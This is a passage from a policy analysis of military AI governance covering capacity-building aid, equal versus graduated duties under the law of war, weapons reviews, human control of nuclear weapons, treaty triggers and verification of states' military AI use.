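| Help | What the army can do afterwards | Likely effect on its combat power |
|---|---|---|
| Legal training | Decide whether a weapon is lawful | Very small |
| Model contracts and supplier checks | Avoid bad purchases and keep access to records | Small |
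| Incident investigation | Find out why a strike went wrong | Small to moderate |
| Testing methods | Measure how often software fails, and where | Moderate |
| Labelled images from the region | Test software and retrain it | Large |
| Operator training | Use the system well and know when to stop it | Large |

Help with testing is especially hard to give without also improving a state's weapons. If engineers find that a drone mistakes farmers' pickups for military vehicles at dusk, they can correct the software, which protects the farmers but also makes the drone more useful against real targets. The test images can also be used to train a new targeting model. Participants in the UN dialogues asked for this kind of representative test data. Operator training raises the same problem. UNODA reports that participants wanted drills on when to disengage a system and refer a decision to a person,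 and a soldier can only practise that by operating the system.

A government that gets free legal training can also use the money it saves to buy drones. Donors can do little about this, but training a few dozen lawyers costs very little compared with buying weapons. A bigger risk is that exporters treat a training certificate as proof that a buyer is responsible and sell it systems they would otherwise have refused.

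None of this is a good argument for withholding help with testing from an army that already has the weapons. The army will use them either way, and better tests may spare some civilians. The case for helping is weaker if the army hasn't yet bought any and has a tense border, because its neighbours could reasonably see a modern test range as the start of a weapons programme.

An outside laboratory could reduce the problem by testing a drone on images from the region and telling the buyer how often the software failed, without sharing the images. The buyer would learn whether to use the system but wouldn't get the data to build a better one. The obstacle is trust, because participants in the consultations worried that reviewers would leak military secrets. Independent review got few votes in most regions and none in Asia-Pacific. Afina reports that some participants suggested vetting the reviewers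 thoroughly or giving the job to parliament or another part of the government. The second option would keep the secrets within the country, but a country that needs outside help with testing is unlikely to have experts available in its parliament.

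## Which duties in war should be the same for every state?

Giving states extra time and outside help to comply suits some duties better than others. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how armies may fight regardless of who started the war, contains some duties that are absolute and others that depend partly on what an army can do. Negotiators who want military AI rules to reflect differences between states need to know which are which, because relaxing an absolute duty would permit attacks that are illegal today.

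### The same rules for both sides

Under the principle of equal application, an invader and the country it invades have the same duties towards civilians and prisoners. The preamble to Additional Protocol I rules out any distinction based on the origin of the conflict or the causes of the parties, as Jacques explains in *Equality of belligerents between States and armed groups* (2025).

These duties also don't depend on how the enemy behaves. Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians, so a state can't bomb a town in retaliation for the bombing of one of its own. Gabriella Blum (2011) notes in *On a Differential Law of War* that most of the protocol now counts as customary law, which also binds states that haven't joined it, such as the United States.

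Soldiers normally have to distinguish themselves from civilians, for example by wearing a uniform. In the 1970s, the negotiators of Protocol I considered an exception for weaker forces. The draft would have required guerrillas in liberation movements to distinguish themselves only during military operations, while government soldiers would have had to do so at all times. Supporters argued that guerrillas facing better-equipped armies could not survive without blending in. Norway and others objected to unequal duties, and the final text gives both sides the same narrow exception, which puts civilians at greater risk.

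States can still agree to unequal rules. Blum considers the Non-Proliferation Treaty the only explicit exception to equal application in this body of law, and it favours stronger states.

### What every attacker owes civilians

The duty of distinction allows forces to attack fighters and military objects but never civilians or their property. It also forbids weapons that a force can't aim at a specific military target. A government can't excuse a breach by saying that it couldn't afford accurate missiles. If its only rockets scatter over several square kilometres, it may fire them at tanks in an empty desert but not at a barracks in a city. An army with less accurate weapons therefore has fewer targets it may lawfully attack.

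Proportionality applies when an attack on a military target is likely to harm civilians. The expected harm must not be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker anticipates. There is no formula for comparing the two. Blum found in 2011 that courts had ruled on the question in only a handful of cases, and had rejected the accusation whenever proportionality was the central issue.

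The seriousness of a threat affects how much incidental harm an attacker may accept. Destroying a launcher about to fire on a city brings a bigger military advantage than destroying one in storage, so it can justify more harm. Lawyers disagree about whether to measure this advantage by the single strike or by its contribution to the wider campaign. But no advantage permits an intentional attack on civilians. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, points out that a state can't escape this ban by arguing that obeying it would put it at too great a military disadvantage.

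An exception for states in mortal danger would be hard to limit, because both sides in a war often believe they are fighting for survival. Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) similarly urges states to reject "national security" as a blanket justification for bypassing regulation.

AI adds a new version of the excuse, that there was no time to check. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force can't use time pressure it deliberately created as an excuse. A ship's crew may really have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, but a headquarters that sets itself a quota of several hundred targets a day could choose a lower one.

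### What "feasible" allows

Capability matters most for the duty of precaution. Under Article 57 of Protocol I, attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military, and take all feasible precautions to minimize civilian harm. "Feasible" usually means practically possible, given humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf reads this as requiring a precaution if the harm it prevents outweighs the military burden it imposes, such as delay, staff time or risk to troops.

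Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and an extra check would halve its errors. If 20% of the targets are wrong, the check spares about 100 wrongly chosen people or buildings. If 1% are wrong, it spares about five. The delay for this check may therefore be compulsory for the first system and optional for the second. This comparison requires knowing the error rate, so Wolf treats measuring it as the first precaution to consider.

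Commanders also have to set the level of certainty at which software marks someone as a fighter. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported that Israel had used a system called Lavender to rate most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The report's accuracy is disputed, but Wolf uses it to illustrate the problem. Suppose 99% of people who match every feature in such a system are fighters, but only half of all fighters match every feature. A lower threshold would find more fighters but also mark more civilians for attack.

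A country that is losing a war will be tempted to lower the threshold, and under Wolf's reading it may count missed fighters as a military disadvantage. But attacks with an extremely high error rate may be indiscriminate, and therefore illegal whatever the advantage, though states have never agreed on a maximum rate.

### Two forces, one target

Suppose two forces each plan to attack a disused school where an informant says an armed group stores rockets. Force A has drones with thermal cameras and a decision-support system tested in the region. Force B has one commercial drone and a few trained staff.

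Force A watches the school for two days. Its software detects that several displaced families sleep in one wing and leave at seven each morning. If A attacks at six although it could easily wait an hour, it breaks the law.

Force B flies its drone at different hours and questions the informant again. It sees men unloading rockets but finds no sign of the families. If it has done everything feasible and the harm it expects is not excessive, its attack at six may be lawful even though it kills the families.

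The rule is the same for both forces, but A has to do more because it can. B's lack of equipment doesn't entitle it to guess, however. If B saw no rockets and still had doubts, it would have to presume that the school was not in military use and hold its fire.

There is good support for expecting more of A. As Blum notes, the Red Cross commentary on Protocol I accepts that a force's ability to identify targets depends largely on its means of detection. Wolf quotes a summary from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, under which commanders must direct their forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets. Better software also lets a commander foresee more, as the ICRC blog notes of attacks on civilian infrastructure. If A's system predicts that bombing a substation will stop the pumps at a hospital, A has to count that harm, while B may have no way of knowing about it.

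It is less clear that owning a decision-support system creates a duty to use it. If tests show that the system detects civilians whom staff miss, and it takes only a few minutes to run, a commander could hardly justify leaving it off. But the aim of the duty is to reduce mistakes, whatever the method. Though Wolf sees no reason why AI must always be worse, he argues that a commander may have to choose the slower method of working without AI if people make fewer errors that way. The most defensible position is that commanders have a duty to use a system if it is available, tested for the conditions at hand and likely to reduce civilian harm without an unreasonable military disadvantage.

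A duty to buy such a system would go much further. The Red Cross commentary doesn't mention such a duty, and several states have explicitly denied that it exists. A government could therefore limit its legal duties by not buying good sensors.

In practice, outsiders already hold advanced forces to a higher standard. Blum cites research finding that Amnesty International criticized US air strikes in Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003 far more than the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israel in 1991. AI could increase this difference. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that AI makes the vague terms of targeting law more mechanical and objective. Investigators can check the error rates that a force measures and records, so a force that keeps no records is harder to accuse. This is an argument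 for requiring every state to keep some records.

### Should stronger states carry heavier duties?

Blum asks whether the law should go beyond feasible precautions and openly demand more of stronger states. She borrows the idea from trade and environmental treaties, where the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities ties a state's duties to its means. States could write different rules for different parties, prosecutors could pursue strong states more readily, or judges could interpret the same standard more strictly for strong states. Blum considers the last option the easiest to imagine politically.

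One argument for giving stronger states heavier duties is that a rich army can buy precise weapons and better intelligence at a smaller sacrifice than a poor one. Another is that equal rules are unfair because their effects are unequal. Strong states can often fight on the enemy's territory and shelter their own people, so most of the civilians at risk belong to the weaker side. Those civilians may also depend on the stronger army for food or medicine, which gives it a special ability to help them.

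The main argument against giving stronger states heavier duties is that their enemies can exploit the extra restraint. Suppose the law barred air forces from bombing an enemy without air defences. The stronger side would have to send in ground troops, and the weaker side might hide among civilians more often, since it could kill more of the soldiers sent to find it. The weaker side would also have a reason not to buy air defences, because they would end its protection. A government that expected its enemy to feed its people could spend less on shelters and more on weapons. Heavier duties might discourage strong states from starting wars but encourage weak ones to do so. Blum concludes that the overall effect on civilians cannot be predicted in general.

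Lowering the standard for weaker forces would leave some civilians with less legal protection simply because the army attacking them was weak. Blum gives a hypothetical case in which a lower standard could still save lives. Weaker forces kill six civilians for every enemy soldier and make no serious effort to obey the law. If the law allowed them four, they might try to comply, and fewer civilians would die. Kevin Jon Heller (2011), in a response also titled *On a Differential Law of War*, objects that proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, so no fixed ratio of deaths can decide whether an attack is lawful.

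Blum also considers making the extra duties conditional, so that they would bind a strong state only while its enemy followed the ordinary rules. This would give the enemy less incentive to exploit the extra duties. Heller calls the idea brilliant but sees almost no chance that strong states would support it. Jacques is pessimistic about unequal law as a whole, because parties to a war typically refuse to accept stricter limits than their opponent's. A breach by one side no longer releases the other from its duties, but fear of retaliation still gives states a reason to obey, since an army that tortures prisoners risks the same treatment of its own captured soldiers.

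Heller thinks that different standards for different states suit precautions better than proportionality, because judges can assess precautions objectively. He also doubts that judges could legitimately read the law more strictly for strong states, since a judge's job is to treat like cases alike. But he finds an overwhelming case for giving strong states one heavier duty, to spend more on precise weapons. Blum is more cautious, though she too thinks this duty is easier to defend than a duty to risk more soldiers' lives.

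A duty to invest in precision gives an enemy little to exploit, but its benefit to civilians is less certain than Heller suggests, because better targeting can also lead an army to strike more often. If errors per strike fall by half but the number of strikes triples, total errors rise by 50%.

Deciding which states are strong is also difficult. Blum treats strength as relative to the adversary in a particular war. India, for example, is stronger than Pakistan but weaker than China, so a treaty that classified it only as strong or only as weak would be wrong for a war with one of them.

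The gap is widest between states and armed groups. Sassòli and Shany (2011), in *Should the obligations of states and armed groups under international humanitarian law*, debated whether the two should have equal duties. Sassòli's contribution, *Introducing a sliding-scale of obligations to address the fundamental inequality* (2011), proposed duties that vary with a group's capacity. He later suggested, in *How will international humanitarian law develop in the future?*, that states adopt core obligations together and that each state and armed group then specify the details for itself. This could suit military AI if the core obligations are demanding, but vague ones would lead to something close to Russia's position that each state should choose its own forms of control.

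### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Protocol I requires parties to review each new weapon they develop or buy to establish whether it would be illegal in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties. Non-parties include the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey, all of which make military drones. Khachatryan writes in an article for the Center for International Policy that non-parties often carry out similar reviews.

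Researchers have found formal review procedures in only about 20 states, including some that aren't parties to the protocol. The true number may be higher, because the protocol doesn't require governments to publish their procedures or results.

Article 36 makes no exception for a state that lacks the skill to test what it buys. Such a state can ask the supplier for its test results and legal review, but it still has to reach its own conclusion, because the two countries may have different duties. For example, the United States could lawfully use an anti-personnel mine that would be illegal for a buyer that has joined the mine ban treaty.

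A small state can still meet the duty if it limits the weapon's use to what the evidence supports. Suppose a drone's maker can show good results only against tanks in open fields by day. The buyer's lawyers could approve it for that use and forbid it in towns or at night until an ally or an outside laboratory had tested it in those conditions. If the maker shares no useful evidence and nobody can run a test, the state shouldn't field the drone.

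Human Rights Watch similarly argues that a force can't comply with the law if it doesn't sufficiently understand how its system behaves. It notes that engineers can only partly test AI systems. Requiring complete understanding would prevent every state from using them, so the standard has to depend on the use. A system that sorts images of an empty sea needs less evidence about how it behaves than one that selects people in a crowded street.

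Updates add to the work of legal review. Khachatryan wants states to reassess a system whenever its software changes or it receives new data or sensors. REAIM's Blueprint only encourages "effective legal review procedures" and doesn't mention updates. A ministry with two lawyers can't review a major update every month, but it can refuse to install an update until they have reviewed it.

Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software needs an Article 36 review, because it advises people and doesn't attack anything itself. The case for reviewing it is strong when staff routinely follow its recommendations, since its errors can then determine whom they attack.

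### Human control of nuclear weapons

Keeping people in control of nuclear weapons is a good candidate for a uniform duty. A mistaken launch could kill people far beyond the countries involved, and a state doesn't need an advanced laboratory to leave the decision to a person. The acceptance condition also seems likely to be met, because a nuclear power whose weapons would survive a first strike loses little if a rival secretly automates its launch decision. L is therefore small, and promising to keep people in control can be worthwhile even without inspections.

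The loss could be greater for a state that fears an attack on its leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed its leaders. Officers in a bunker reportedly still made the final decision. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, although it doesn't say that a machine would decide.

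Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some kind of commitment to human control. The wording in the table comes from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which lists no commitment by Israel or North Korea. Israel has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons.

| State | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| United States | To keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | May 2026, repeating a 2022 policy |
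| United Kingdom | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | June 2022 |
| France | "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use, in a joint paper with the US and UK | August 2022, noted again in 2026 |
| China | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in a joint statement with the US | November 2024 |
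| Russia | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) | 2026 |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" | February 2026 |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges all nuclear powers to endorse it | 2025 |

These are political statements, so a government could abandon them without breaking a treaty. They also differ in scope. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) describes the statement by China and the United States as an echo of the 2022 joint paper, but the statement leaves out the actions that inform and carry out a decision. Russia's phrase "decisive role" is looser still, because it could leave many steps to machines.

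States could agree on the same words and still mean different things, since each country has its own understanding of human control, according to the Stockholm institute SIPRI. In the Pentagon's usage, a weapon with a human "in the loop" can engage only targets that a person has selected and authorized. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can act alone unless someone stops it. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions of human control for nuclear operations and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice.

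A UN resolution quoted in CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026) goes further than promises about the launch decision, calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The scope is wider because a president can make the final decision and still be badly misinformed. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in other parts of these systems may give leaders false confidence in what they are told.

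In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. A state that promised only to keep humans in control of the final launch decision could still replace an officer in Petrov's role with software.

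## How could obligations for military AI be graduated, and could they be checked?

Civilians should have the same protection whichever army attacks, but governments could vary many related duties, such as how an army must test its software or what it must report to other states. Graduated obligations need a trigger, a fact that determines when a heavier duty begins. For example, a treaty could add duties once a state trains its own military AI models, or once it uses AI to recommend targets. The choice of trigger determines which states avoid the heavier duties and what other governments have to find out, which is difficult if the trigger depends on how an army uses its software.

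### Five triggers

The table's grouping and sample duties are illustrative. Governments and researchers have proposed parts of them, but nobody has proposed a treaty that combines all five.

| Trigger | Sample duty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A state's capability | Advanced states publish a summary of each weapons review | A state can use a dangerous system daily and still count as a beginner |
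| Risk of the use | Any army that uses AI to recommend targets first tests it in local conditions | One program can serve several uses |
| Time since joining | A new party reports serious incidents from its third year | A war may start in its second year |
| Role | Exporters hand over test results with every sale | A free model has no exporter |
| Region or pair of rivals | Two neighbours warn each other before exercises with autonomous drones | The states that most need the measure may be the least willing |

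A capability trigger follows the Blueprint's idea of stages most directly. Negotiators could pick three signs of an advanced military, such as training its own models, running secure data centres and exporting AI-enabled weapons, and apply the heavier duties to any state that shows at least two. No government appears to have proposed such a test. China's call for tiered management comes closest, but it may not refer to tiers of states. This trigger would place the heavier duties on states able to meet them, but capability is a poor guide to danger because a state can buy a system it could not build.

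Existing texts give much more support to a trigger based on use. Norway told the UN Secretary-General that safeguards for human control matter more "the closer the application is to combat operations", and Argentina wanted a clear distinction between lethal and non-lethal uses. The REAIM Pathways call for human involvement that fits the function and operational context, and for armed forces to link each system to the uses they have tested it for. The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert group the Dutch government launched in 2023, sorts military uses of AI in a matrix that goes well beyond autonomous weapons. Its *Responsible by Design* (GC REAIM, 2025) also proposes red lines for AI in nuclear decisions.

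None of these texts spells out a full scale of duties. One could look like this:

- For logistics software, an army records what it uses and names the official responsible.
- For decision support, it also tests the software in local conditions, trains the operators and logs every recommendation.
- For autonomous weapons, it adds limits on targets, area and time, and repeats the legal review after each major update.
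- For nuclear command, a person makes every decision to use a weapon, with no exceptions.

Obligations that depend on how a system is used are hard to apply when its use changes. Persi Paoli and colleagues sort military operations into armed conflict, other operations that need force (such as fighting pirates), support for police and border guards, and assistance such as disaster relief, but they note that these categories overlap. An army might buy a drone to find flood victims and use it against insurgents a year later. The heavier obligations would have to begin with the new use, so someone would have to notice the change.

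Time since joining a treaty is the easiest trigger to check, because the joining date is public. It suits duties that take preparation. For example, REAIM encourages each government to name a national contact, such as a chief responsible AI officer, and a new party could do that in its first year. But the joining date doesn't show what the army is doing. A safer rule would restart the count each time the army received a new system. The Pathways already call for a structured period of training before a system's operational use, so an army that bought a second system would have to train again.

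Most states will buy their military AI, so duties based on role could reach many armies through a few sellers. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend strict training requirements in any transfer of military AI between governments. GC REAIM offers specific guidance for companies as well as states. ABC News reports that UNIDIR is developing voluntary guidelines for industry. A treaty could go further by requiring exporters to disclose known faults and to warn all their customers if one of them finds a new fault.

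Roles overlap, however. India buys, develops and exports weapons, and any buyer that retrains a model becomes partly its developer. If that model later misidentifies a bus, the exporter can blame the retraining and the buyer can blame the original model. The two would need to agree in their contract who tests what after a change.

### Measures between neighbours and rivals

States in the same region, or a pair of rivals, can agree on measures that would never win support worldwide. The UN Secretary-General considers regional organizations "uniquely equipped" to develop confidence-building measures, which make a state's conduct more predictable to others, and encourages states to tailor them to AI. Some regional talks on military AI have begun. In 2024 a working group on the subject met at a conference of defence ministers from the Americas in Mendoza, Argentina, to work on international standards.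 In February 2025 the defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a joint statement about cooperation on AI in defence.

Persi Paoli and colleagues list measures that such groups could adopt, such as notifying each other of exercises or deployments that involve AI, setting up joint groups of technical experts, and reporting accidents and near misses. *Trust by Design*, a brief from the Canadian institute CIGI, also recommends voluntary reporting and regional strategies to reduce risk. Notification takes little effort and could prevent a dangerous mistake. If 200 drones take off together near a border, the neighbour has only minutes to decide whether it is watching an exercise or an attack.

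Regions are an imperfect way to group states, though. ASEAN includes both Singapore, which has its own principles for military AI, and Laos, one of the poorest countries in Asia. Its members can also be enemies, as when Thailand and Cambodia fought across their border in July 2025, five months after their ministers adopted the joint statement. South Asia's regional organization has not held a summit since 2014, largely because of hostility between India and Pakistan.

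Rivals can still agree on narrow measures. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. The exchange has continued through several crises, probably because it takes almost no effort and reveals little that the other side doesn't already know.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a bilateral "notification mechanism" with China for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). Within a week, after a summit in Washington, both governments said they had agreed to set up such a channel and to speed up work on military crisis communications (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

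The channel's purpose is still vague. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as referring to "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese government as referring to "AI incidents". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries also planned to share testing methods at talks in Shenzhen in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that, days before those talks, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

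The channel may also fail to reach the armed forces. Bessent runs the US Treasury, while an accident with a military drone would be a matter for the Pentagon. The two militaries held their annual talks on crisis communication on 2–3 November, but neither the US account, Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), nor the Chinese one, Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), mentions AI.

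Suppose an autonomous American boat rams a Chinese coast guard ship. Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing within minutes that the boat had malfunctioned. But a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message, so Argüello recommends mechanisms to distinguish accidents and malfunctions from deliberate acts. Washington could, for instance, promise to share the boat's logs afterwards. The channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

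### One targeting system in four states

An invented example shows how much the choice of trigger matters. Suppose a company in Velmark sells software that finds vehicles in drone video and recommends targets. Four states use it, one for each combination of stage and threat.

| State | Stage | Threat | Use of the software | Targets recommended for real attacks each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsia | Advanced | High | Guards a disputed border | 4,000 |
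| Velmark | Advanced | Low | Supports a small force on missions abroad | 1,000 |
| Korun | Early | High | Fights an armed group every day | 11,000 |
| Ombria | Early | Low | Searches for missing fishing boats | 0 |

A treaty requires testing in local conditions, a log of every recommendation and a yearly report on serious incidents. A capability trigger limits these duties to states that train their own military models and own a test range. Tarsia and Velmark qualify. Korun doesn't, although it uses the software about 30 times a day. The treaty therefore covers only 5,000 of the 16,000 recommendations (31%) and excludes the army that relies on the software most.

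The exemption could lead to deaths in Korun. Suppose 6% of the recommendations there, or 660 a year, are wrong because the software confuses tractors with military trucks. A local test might show that most of the errors happen at dusk. If the army then stopped using the software at dusk and the error rate fell to 3%, it would receive about 330 fewer wrong recommendations a year. Staff may catch some of the errors without a test, but they would not know when errors were most likely.

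With a use trigger, the same duties begin when an army uses the software to recommend targets for real attacks. The treaty then covers all 16,000 recommendations. Ombria only has to register the software and name an official, because it uses the software to look for fishermen.

Korun pays the most to comply. Tarsia and Velmark already have engineers and test ranges, so compliance costs them $1 million a year each. Korun has to rent a range, hire foreign specialists and collect its own images, which costs $4 million, or 2% of its $200 million defence budget. The use trigger raises c in the acceptance condition for a government that already fears its enemies.

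The treaty could shift part of this cost to the exporter. If the company in Velmark tested the software once for Korun's region and sold it to five armies there, each army's share of the $4 million would be $800,000. Korun's government would still object to waiting for the results during a war. Until the test is finished, the treaty could limit the software to conditions the company has already tested, but Korun's soldiers would then lose it in many of the places where they are fighting.

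Exempting threatened states would be worse than either trigger. It would excuse Tarsia and Korun, so the treaty would cover only 1,000 recommendations, or about 6%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is likely to be common, because states that are fighting or expect to fight have the most reason to use targeting software.

### What outsiders can see

Obligations that depend on how an army uses its AI work only if other governments can find out about that use. An army can show visitors a drone that requires a person's approval before it fires, then load different software after they leave. Even an honest declaration can go out of date without the government's knowledge, because some suppliers can update their systems remotely.

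Governments could look for indirect signs of military AI, but the obvious ones are weak. A defence budget may list drones, computers and software together, and it won't show a model that an army downloaded for free. Computing power is a better sign for the few states that train large models, because they need thousands of chips in buildings that satellites can photograph. But a large data centre may mostly serve banks, and a small computer costing a few hundred dollars can recognize vehicles from a drone. Published doctrine shows what a ministry wants its soldiers to do, but they may ignore it or improvise with new tools years before any doctrine covers them.

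As part of verification, inspectors could use digital fingerprints to check whether a drone runs the software that an army tested. A mathematical function turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing a single parameter of a model produces a different string. The army could register the fingerprint of the version it had tested. An inspector would later compute the fingerprint of the software on the drone and compare the two, without reading the code. Some gambling regulators check slot machines in a similar way.

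Suppose an army secretly runs untested software on one drone in ten, and inspectors choose 20 drones at random from a large fleet. The chance that they catch at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. This works only if the army can't choose the drones or reload the software before the inspectors arrive. Even if the software on every inspected drone matches the tested version, the army could load something else the next day. Argüello expects that military AI will not necessarily allow the intrusive inspections that governments accept for nuclear material. She proposes that each state keep an inventory of its models, data and suppliers, along with test records and a log of changes, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

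### Four ways to check

Without full inspections, governments could combine weaker checks. The table compares four.

| Check | What others learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a state admits to using | Anything it leaves out |
| Incident reports | Which systems failed, and how | Failures without witnesses |
| Exporters' records | What a state bought, and when | Home-made, copied or free software |
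| Inspection of test procedures | Whether an army tests competently | Whether it fights with the version it tested |

Pakistan has suggested a declaration system. It told the UN Secretary-General that the General Assembly's disarmament committee should keep a catalogue of military AI capabilities and risks, based on information that states volunteer. A later working group could negotiate something more permanent, such as a UN register of military applications of AI. For now, Pakistan preferred to use existing forums.

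The UN Register of Conventional Arms gives some idea of how states might treat such a register. Since 1992 governments have been able to report their yearly imports and exports of tanks, warships, combat aircraft and other major weapons. More than 170 states have reported at least once. About 125 reported for 2001, but fewer than 80 have done so for most years since the early 2010s. Officials stop reporting when there are no consequences for failing to report. Participation has been persistently low in the Middle East, one of the regions where rivals most need the information. China stopped reporting in the late 1990s because the United States had listed US arms sales to Taiwan, and resumed about nine years later.

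The arms register has still been useful, because both the exporter and the buyer can report each sale. If an exporter reports 20 tanks and the buyer reports nothing, other governments still learn about the tanks. The largest exporters have usually reported, so the register has covered most of the official trade even when many importers did not report. A register for military AI would lose part of this advantage, because a state that develops its own software has no trading partner to report it. Sales would also be harder to count, since a single licence may cover ten drones or ten thousand. The register would be most informative about finished systems that one government sells to another.

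Lies in incident reports are easier to expose than lies about software, because survivors, journalists and the other side may all see a drone hit a bus, while nobody outside an army sees it change a line of code. REAIM recommends incident reporting mainly within each state, and Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend it between states as well. But reporting makes an honest state look more accident-prone than a secretive one, and a report might serve as evidence of a war crime. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states agreed within five months to notify each other of reactor accidents that could spread radiation across borders, but they left reports on accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary. Governments may make the same distinction for AI and share failures in logistics or training long before they share failures in combat.

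The UN's work on small arms is a partial model for exporters' records. Under a 2005 instrument, states agreed to mark guns and keep records so that investigators who find a gun in a war zone can ask who sold it. An exporter of military AI could similarly record each buyer, version and update. Tracing would be harder than with guns, because a buyer can copy a program and pass it on with the same version number. The records could at least show which buyers had received the version that investigators found in a wreck.

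Inspecting test procedures would reveal the least about an army's plans. Visitors could read the test manual, interview the engineers and watch the software sort images it had never seen before. REAIM suggests visits to facilities "where feasible and consistent with national security", which gives every government an easy way to refuse. Good test results can also mislead. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognized emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An army could similarly show visitors a special version of its software, though digital fingerprints would make that harder if inspectors could later check a drone in the field.

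These checks are good enough for rules that states mostly want to keep anyway, such as testing requirements, because an army that cheats on its tests puts its own soldiers at risk. They are too weak for a ban that a threatened state fears its rival will break, because v in the acceptance condition would stay close to zero.

### How states could game the categories

A graduated treaty would give governments a reason to place themselves in the group with the lightest duties. Members of the World Trade Organization decide for themselves whether they are developing countries, a status that brings longer deadlines and other concessions. South Korea claimed that status until 2019, when its income per person was similar to Spain's. China promised only in September 2025 to seek no new concessions, and it still calls itself a developing country. Governments could understate their military AI more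 easily than their national income, which outside economists can estimate. An army could list targeting software as a training tool or divide one programme into several that each stay below a threshold.

Governments can also shape the categories before a treaty exists. Bruun and colleagues report that in the 2025 talks on autonomous weapons, China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description. Other states warned that this could leave a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, and feared that leaving out "identify" would also cover ordinary guided missiles. Under their wording, an army might have an operator mark ten vehicles as possible targets, let the weapon choose among them, and argue that the weapon was not autonomous.

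Afina and Persi Paoli, in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, consider universal definitions unattainable because each country's priorities, culture and legal traditions shape its own. They recommend a shared lexicon that records how different states use each term. That would expose some evasive uses of language but wouldn't settle whose definition decides a state's duties. Negotiators could reduce the problem by describing functions in plain terms. "Software whose output affects which target an army attacks" is harder to evade than "targeting system", though lawyers would still dispute its meaning.

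Outside review is one remedy for false classifications. Governments review each other's laws against money laundering through the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes the results and lists the countries with serious failings. Being listed hurts a country because banks become wary of it. A bad report on an army's testing would have a similar effect only if exporters refused to sell to that army. Reviewers would also need access to secrets, an obstacle that Afina records from the REAIM consultations. More governments might accept a review of written policies, but it would not show whether armies follow them.

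A state could also claim to be under permanent threat. Expiry dates would force its government to justify an exemption again each year, but the exemption could still be renewed indefinitely. Israel has been in a declared state of emergency since 1948, and although its law has limited each declaration to a year since the 1990s, parliament has renewed it every time. A long series of renewals doesn't prove abuse, however, because some threats do last. South Korea could honestly cite North Korea every year for decades.

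Each renewal could carry conditions. A government that wanted to postpone publishing its weapons reviews for another year might first have to report last year's serious incidents in confidence, or let an ally examine its tests. It would also have to name the duty it wanted to postpone and the system involved, so that a threat from the sea would not excuse an army from testing its software for use in cities. These conditions are hypothetical, and a country fighting for survival might leave the treaty rather than ask other governments for permission.

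Finally, a state could move the work to a partner with lighter obligations. Shipowners have long done something similar by registering their ships in countries with lax rules. An army could have an ally's data centre analyse its drone video and send back a list of targets, then declare that it operates no targeting software. Afina and Persi Paoli recommend that states recognize each other's regulations, which would reduce costs for companies and armies. Mutual recognition would also let a company seek approval wherever the tests are easiest, unless the states first agreed on a minimum standard.

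Port authorities inspect foreign ships in their harbours, whatever flag they fly. A similar rule for military AI would make the army that carries out an attack responsible for checking that the software it relies on has been tested. To act on a list of targets produced by software, its officers would need evidence that someone had tested the software for the conditions in which they were using it, even if it ran in another country. The supplier would have to provide that evidence as a condition of the sale.

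Duties on suppliers would reach many armies that have no testers of their own, but their effect depends on how many suppliers take part. If Velmark's company refuses to sell to Korun without a local test, a competitor outside the treaty may soon make the sale instead. Exporters that obey the rule would then lose business and press their governments to relax it. Korun could also download an open-weight model and adapt it with a few engineers, and then only Korun itself could be held to the duty.
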